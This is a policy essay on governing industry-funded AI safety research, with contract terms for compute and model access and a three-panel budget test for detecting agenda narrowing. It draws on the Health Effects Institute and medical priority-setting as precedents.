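### Carmakers and the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, in Boston, has the longest record of the four. In 1977 Congress told carmakers not to use emission controls that posed an unreasonable risk to health. Carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency needed evidence that both would trust, so they set up the institute in 1980. They each pay half of its core budget.

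Its structure separates the jobs that a sponsor might want to influence:

- An independent board oversees the institute. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, was its first chairman.
- A research committee of outside scientists draws up a five-year plan after consulting the sponsors and others, and chooses the projects.
- A different committee reviews the finished work. Its members have no part in choosing or supervising the projects.
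- The institute publishes the results together with the reviewers' commentary, whichever side they favour, and it doesn't recommend policies.

Carmakers pay into a common budget, so a company that dislikes one study can't cancel it by withdrawing that study's money. It would have to stop funding the whole institute, which would be much more public. Even if every carmaker left, the government's half of the budget would remain.

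The institute has produced results that must have been unwelcome to carmakers. In the 1980s regulators began to doubt some important research on carbon monoxide, and the institute paid for a new study of men with heart disease. That study, Allred and colleagues (1989), found that even low levels of the gas brought on chest pain sooner during exercise.

The most famous test of its independence involved research done by others. In *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (1993), Dockery, Pope and colleagues followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that, after allowing for smoking and other risks, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The government relied on this finding when it proposed stricter limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the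 researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

Harvard University, where the study was based, asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute appointed a team under Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician, which checked samples of the data against the original records and repeated the calculations. The team then tried many other statistical models and looked for alternative explanations, such as differences between the cities in income or climate. In 2000 it reported that the reanalysis largely confirmed the original result, and that the risk was greater for people with less education.

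This is strong evidence that industry funding does not have to determine what research finds. The carmakers helped pay for a check that could have weakened the case for regulation but strengthened it instead. The reanalysis also let outsiders examine confidential records without making them public, which AI safety researchers often need to do. But two well-known studies can't show how the sponsors affected the institute's lesser-known choices of topic. An institute that studies the health effects of emissions is also unlikely to ask whether cities should have fewer cars.

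In 1993 the National Research Council published an outside review of the institute's structure and performance. The institute has kept separate research and review committees since then.

The comparison with AI is weaker because researchers could study pollution, like smoking, without the industry's permission. If AI researchers also needed a developer's computers or models, an equal share of the money and a well-designed committee would not be enough.

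The four programmes compare as follows:

| | Who chose the problems | Who picked the grants | What companies gave | What they could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK AISI, with seven advisers | UK AISI, then a separate panel; backers could add their own scoring | Money and computing credits | Support for later rounds, and any credits they had not yet supplied |
| AI Safety Fund | Meridian, within a mission shared with the funders; the Forum since 2025 | Meridian at first; the Forum now runs the fund | Part of more than $10 million | Further contributions |
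| Fairness in AI | The foundation and Amazon | The foundation, through peer review | Half of a planned $20 million | Further contributions |
| Health Effects Institute | A committee of outside scientists, after consulting the sponsors | The same committee | Half of the core budget | Future contributions to the whole institute |

### Computing power

A company that gives cash has little control over a project once the money has arrived. It keeps more control if it gives computing power, because the researchers need that throughout the project. Suppose a team has £300,000 of public money for salaries and £100,000 of a company's computing credits, and three-quarters of its planned experiments need the credits. The company could stop those experiments by withdrawing the credits, even though it provides only a quarter of the budget.

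A company's support can influence researchers even if the company never threatens them. Computing credits usually work with only one supplier, so a team builds its software around that supplier's machines. If the work takes longer than expected, the researchers have to ask for more credits, and they may prefer not to publish something awkward for the company at that point. Free computing also biases a team towards large experiments, as AI Forge's resources could.

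Transformer reported that Anthropic would provide computing resources for the Alignment Project alongside AWS. The institute had thought about confidentiality, since applicants could request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons. If all 60 projects had used equal shares of AWS's £5 million in credits, each would have received about £83,000. A public reserve of £500,000 could then have replaced the credits of six projects. That could stop a dispute over one or two projects from ending them, but it would not protect the programme if AWS left altogether.

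Donations of computing power can be much larger than this. In October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, promised British safety researchers $250 million of computing power over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) values the pledge at $50 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), university researchers will use the computing power to study the safety of AI agents, the security of open models, and defences against threats in real-world settings.

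These are worthwhile subjects. The first two also suit Nvidia, which sells more chips when companies trust agents and when more organisations run open models themselves. The public may still gain from the offer on balance, but it could draw researchers away from other subjects. British cloud companies will supply the computing, but when Nvidia announced the offer it had not settled which ones, or on what terms. The universities should therefore ask for the terms they want before they plan five years of research around the gift.

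### Model access

Money can usually replace lost computing power, but if a developer refuses to share its newest model, nobody else can supply it. The level of access also matters. A team that can only send questions to a model might notice a false answer. To find out whether the model had worked out the true answer first, the team would probably need to see the model's internal activity or its unedited written reasoning.

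Access can steer a project in less obvious ways. Researchers' questions usually pass through the developer's servers, so the company could see what they are looking for and fix the examples they found before they publish. Users would benefit if the company fixed the underlying fault, but fixing only the examples would be misleading. Developers also retire old models, so a year-long study might describe a model that nobody can use any more. No one could then repeat the experiments, and the company could say that the problem had gone away.

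A developer's bluntest option is to cut off researchers' access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a browser tool that volunteers had installed. Facebook cited its privacy obligations under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the agreement did not require this. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI developers' terms of use have a similar effect even when unenforced. Testing how a model could be misused involves doing things the terms forbid, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

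Developers have good reasons for some restrictions. A model with its safeguards off could help a criminal, and a university laboratory may be much easier to break into than a developer's own systems. But a company can give the same reasons for refusing a study that would embarrass it, so someone outside the company has to be able to judge whether those reasons are real.

### What the contract should say

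The funder should sign one contract with each company before it opens a call for proposals, so that 60 universities don't have to negotiate separately with firms whose help they need. These terms would answer the main weaknesses in the earlier programmes:

| Weakness | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Backers of the Alignment Project could score applications by their own criteria. | Company money goes into a common budget. No company scores applications or reserves its money for a topic. |
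| Amazon helped to frame the call as well as paying for it. | The funder publishes the call before it accepts a company's contribution towards it. |
| A company can stop paying partway through a programme. | The company pays its full contribution to the funder or a trustee before the first award. |
| The AI Safety Fund passed to its sponsors' own industry body. | The contract names a replacement manager with no ties to developers. |
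| Limits on publication could depend on who was paying. | Researchers can publish all their findings. The company has 30 days to identify security risks or confidential material, and independent reviewers settle any dispute. |
| Computing credits can run out or tie a team to one supplier. | The supplier guarantees capacity until six months after the planned end of each project. It cannot approve or inspect experiments, and the funder keeps a cash reserve. |
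| A developer can close accounts, limit access or retire a model. | The contract names the model versions and the depth of access, and keeps those versions available for a year after publication. The developer can suspend access only for a specific security reason, which an independent panel reviews within a week. |

Paying in advance matters because the developer's opinion of the first results then doesn't affect the budget. If a developer instead promises £6 million in three equal yearly payments, it still holds £4 million after the first year, and everyone involved knows it. A company that can't pay the full amount at the start could provide a bank guarantee.

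The 30-day period needs firm limits, or it could turn into a veto. The company should have to point to particular passages, and the reviewers should ask whether publishing them would help an attacker, not whether it would hurt the company. If the reviewers decide it would help an attacker, the researchers can remove those passages and publish the rest. The Forum's biology study already leaves this kind of decision to independent experts.

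The funder also has to limit its own powers. The Alignment Project pays grants monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. If a team can't finish and has no valid reason, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. These are normal ways to protect public money, but the contract should state that an unwelcome finding is never grounds for stopping payment, and that losing access to a company's computing power or model is a valid reason for not finishing.

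The Alignment Project's terms on ownership are worth copying. Researchers own what they invent but give the project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. A good method for detecting deception could then reach every developer, including those that paid nothing.

Some companies will find these terms too strict, and the funder may lose contributions. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the Alignment Project might have funded about 48 projects instead of 60, a real loss. A government or philanthropist could replace that money, but neither can buy access to a model that its developer won't share. A funder should therefore turn down cash that comes with a say over the grants, but be more willing to accept restricted access. It should publish the restrictions alongside the results so that readers know which questions the researchers couldn't ask.

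## Testing a draft agenda for narrowing

A funder with sensible rules on seats, money and access can still end up with an agenda that suits developers better than the public. Before publishing a draft, the funder can check how much developers' involvement changed how the draft allocates funding, and how much of that change their evidence justifies.

### Dividing the budget three times

The test compares three ways of dividing the same budget. An independent panel makes the starting division before it sees anything from developers. It makes the informed division after reading developers' written evidence on incidents, failed methods and limits on access. A joint panel that includes developers then reads and discusses the same evidence and makes the joint division.

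In an invented case, the panels divide £100 million among four topics (figures in £ million):

| | Robustness | Interpretability | Interacting AI systems | Harms from deployed products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Informed division | 35 | 25 | 22 | 18 |
| Joint division | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 |

The shift between two divisions is half the sum of the absolute differences. Halving the sum avoids counting each pound moved twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

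- From starting to joint: ½ × (15 + 10 + 10 + 15) = £25 million
- From starting to informed: ½ × (10 + 0 + 3 + 7) = £10 million
- From informed to joint: ½ × (5 + 10 + 7 + 8) = £15 million

The joint panel therefore moved £25 million away from the starting division. The evidence accounts for £10 million of this, and £15 million is unexplained.

The figures add up only because no topic gained money at one step and lost it at the next. If the joint panel had gone back to 25 for each topic, the total shift would be zero, even though the panel had undone every change the independent panel made in response to the evidence. A funder should therefore always compare the informed and joint divisions directly.

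Both panels also have to answer the same question. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a workshop of 14 people scored possible priorities for importance, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Only two priorities ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. If one panel judges importance and the other judges cost-effectiveness, the test will show a large shift that developers did not cause. Both panels should judge what an extra pound of public money would add, given what companies already spend.

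An even split may only mean that the panel didn't know how to choose, in which case the list of topics determines how much each area gets. If the list had divided robustness into jailbreaks and corrupted training data, an even split of five topics would have given robustness £40 million simply because it was listed twice. People without ties to developers should settle the list first, and they should leave out any ring-fenced money, which the joint panel can't move.

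### Patients, researchers and drug companies

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative launched in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships to choose questions for medical research on a particular condition. Each partnership starts with an open survey. An information specialist merges similar questions, and the partnership removes those that reliable, up-to-date reviews have already answered. People then vote for a shortlist of up to 30 questions. At a final workshop, small groups rank the shortlist in up to three rounds, changing members at least once, and then the whole meeting agrees on ten.

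Partnerships cannot take commercial funding, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* lists openness about participants' vested interests as one of the alliance's key values.

In *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (2015), Crowe, Fenton and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with random samples of trials that had recruited patients in Britain. They looked at 879 non-commercial trials and 803 commercial ones, registered between 2003 and 2012, and counted the treatments that each group mentioned. These are the corrected figures from Crowe and colleagues' erratum:

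| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Therapy, exercise, education, social care and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

By the measure used for the budget, commercial trials are 68 percentage points away from what patients and clinicians wanted, which is unsurprising because drug companies test drugs. Non-commercial trials are also 27 points away, even though companies were not behind them. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design than trials of treatments such as psychological therapy, and that some questions never occur to researchers. For example, the asthma partnership found so much enthusiasm for studying breathing exercises that a trial of them won funding.

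The comparison is rough because it counts treatments rather than money, and the trial registry may miss other kinds of research on non-drug treatments. Groups of patients can also be a poor guide to what patients in general want. *Learning from our mistakes* (Harth, 2017) criticised an exercise on fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, that had used the alliance's method. Harth thought that neither the patients nor the professionals were representative enough, and that their answers contained nothing new.

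Still, the 27 points are a good reason not to treat an unexplained £15 million as proof of self-interest. It could also come from chance, or from things developers know but did not write down.

### Could it be chance?

Two panels of reasonable people will rarely divide a budget exactly the same way. Suppose experts' figures for each topic have a standard deviation of £10 million, and each panel averages its members' figures. Two panels of 12 from the same pool of experts would then differ by about £6.5 million on average, and two panels of three by about £13 million. Chance could easily explain a £15 million gap between the smaller panels, but probably not between the larger ones.

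These figures assume that members decide separately. In a real meeting one persuasive person can sway everybody, so a better way to measure the variation is to give a second, independent panel the same evidence. If that panel chose £32 million, £28 million, £20 million and £20 million, it would be only £5 million away from the informed division, and the joint panel's £15 million would look unusual. One extra panel is only a rough guide, but more are affordable, since paying 12 people £500 a day for three days costs £18,000, compared with a budget of £100 million.

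Small numbers are a problem in published rankings too. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each research area's average score for importance by its average score for tractability, both out of five. The top area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, but only three people rated its importance, and all three gave it a five. If one had given it a two, the area would have dropped to joint fourteenth.

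### Could developers know something they didn't write down?

An engineer who has watched several monitoring systems fail may be right to distrust the next one, even if they can't cite a document that shows why. Such tacit knowledge is a good reason to involve developers in writing the agenda, but anyone can claim to have it.

The funder can ask members of the joint panel to write down their reasons for each change, then show those reasons to the independent panel without names. Suppose the independent panel then chooses 38, 31, 18 and 13. This differs by £9 million from its informed division and by £6 million from the joint panel's division, and chance could explain the £6 million. Most of the original £15 million gap between the panels would then have come from arguments that people without a stake found convincing.

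*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method, a Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. The experts answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. Before each new round, they saw the others' answers and anonymous reasons, and could change their own ratings. Anonymity is useful here because it prevents an argument from gaining weight from a famous laboratory's name.

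A convincing reason can still be wrong, and developers' staff may just be better at arguing about their own field. The funder could also ask for predictions. Someone who wants more money for robustness might predict that an expert will break a particular defence within six months. The funder can check this when it next revises the agenda, and give more weight to people whose predictions come true.

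It also helps if everyone on the joint panel privately records a division before and after the discussion. Suppose the panel has nine independent members and three developers, and the joint division is the average of their 12 figures. If the independent members had kept to the informed division on average, the developers would have needed to give minus £6 million to interacting AI systems and minus £14 million to harms from products. Nobody can give a negative amount, so some of the independent members must have changed their minds. The funder could see from the private records who did, and ask whether they had learned something or just deferred to the developers.

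### Could it be self-interest?

The most direct check is whether the money moved towards topics that companies already fund. In the invented case, all £15 million went to robustness and interpretability, which made up 29 of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. The money came from research on harms to users and on interacting AI systems, topics on which they found no company papers.

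This looks suspicious, but with only four topics it is weak evidence. If two topics gained money at random, the chance that they were the two that companies fund most would be one in six. With ten topics, five of which gained, the chance of a perfect match would be one in 252. The test is therefore worth running on narrower, more numerous topics, using the confidential spending figures that developers give the funder.

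Companies may also spend money on a topic because they have good reason to think it matters. Even then, their spending is a reason to spend less public money on it. A joint panel that moves money towards such a topic needs to explain what work the companies will not fund.

Gekker and colleagues give a good example of checking an agenda for conflicts of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. Their agenda recommends standards for testing, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and methods for auditing AI companies, which ranked seventh for importance. They disclose that both could expand Irregular's market and that its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop.

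RAND, the research organisation where several of the other authors work, sent the disclosure to independent reviewers along with the paper. It asked them whether any feature of the method could systematically favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. A public funder could ask reviewers of its own agenda the same two questions. Reviewers can spot an unfair scoring system, but they can't know what the workshop would have chosen if Irregular had not helped to design it. A funder that runs an independent panel alongside the joint one can compare what the two choose.

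Someone judging an existing agenda may be able to compare its drafts instead. If the organisers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus published its earlier drafts and the comments on them, outsiders could see which changes followed requests from developers' staff.

### What surveys show about employers

If working for a company changes what people think is important, surveys of AI researchers should show it. The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest to the question a safety funder has to answer. They invited 515 researchers to rate technical research areas by importance and tractability, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey defined an area as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm from AI that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. It defined an area as tractable if an extra $10 million over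 two years would bring significant progress.

Roughly half of the respondents who described themselves were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or for non-profits. The survey asked about employers, but the published results don't show whether answers differed by employer. Most areas received only a handful of ratings, so such a comparison would not have been reliable.

The results give a funder some reason to question the joint panel's cut to research on interacting AI systems. Every area under that heading ranked in the top 30. Security for groups of AI agents scored 18.29 out of 25, compared with 12.19 for defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, although the first score is based on about seven ratings and the second on about four.

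The survey is much less help with harms from deployed products. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, including all 20 on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. A reader who saw only the ranking might wrongly conclude that experts considered these areas unimportant. The survey's definition of importance would also have counted against research on harms that are small for each person but affect many people.

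The best evidence on how AI researchers' worries differ by employer comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from June and July 2024. One question asked what worried them most about AI. Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and less likely to name damage to the environment (almost none against 2%). Company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

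These differences are small, and they nearly vanished on one question where companies had a lot at stake. Among researchers, 47% in universities and 43% in industry thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's text or images. Company employees evidently don't just repeat their employers' views. But a small panel of them might well include no one who worried much about the environment.

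Most respondents to the survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. But only about one in 19 of the researchers invited completed the survey, and its questions were about worries rather than research budgets. "Industry" also covered all kinds of firms, not just frontier developers.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is more recent, but only nine of its experts said they worked for frontier AI companies, too few for a useful comparison. It does show how much a question's wording can matter for research on product harms. The risk of people relying too heavily on AI or using it unsafely ranked 20th of 24 when experts in each field rated severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

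A funder therefore can't yet learn from surveys how differently developers' staff would divide a safety budget. The divisions made privately by members of its own joint panel would be more useful, because they would apply to the specific people and budget involved.

### When developers choose the evidence

The three-division test has a serious weakness, because it treats any shift that follows the written evidence as justified. Suppose developers send detailed reports on robustness and interpretability and almost nothing on the other two topics. The independent panel might then choose 40, 33, 16 and 11. The evidence would appear to account for £23 million of the £25 million shift, so the agenda would pass even though developers had got nearly everything they wanted. This could happen without any dishonesty, since companies have more to report on the subjects they study most.

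A funder can check for narrowing by asking the independent panel to explain every cut. In the original case, the evidence led the panel to give robustness an extra £10 million. Taking that equally from the other three topics would have cost each about £3.3 million, but research on harms from products lost £7 million. The larger cut might be right if developers had supplied sound studies showing that few users come to harm. If they had sent nothing, the panel had learned nothing new about the topic and should restore the difference.

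The funder should also collect evidence from independent testers, government institutes and groups that represent users. It could then give one independent panel only the developers' evidence and another the full collection. If the panel with the full collection chose 30, 23, 22 and 25, its division would differ from the informed division by £7 million, all of it added to harms from products. The funder would need to compare this difference with the usual gap between panels before concluding that the developers' evidence was one-sided.

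Outside evidence won't always be enough, because companies hold most of the records of how people use their products. If a company won't let an independent evaluator check those records, the funder should treat the missing evidence as a reason to pay for independent research on the topic. It shouldn't let the joint panel cut the topic's budget on the grounds that nobody has shown harm.
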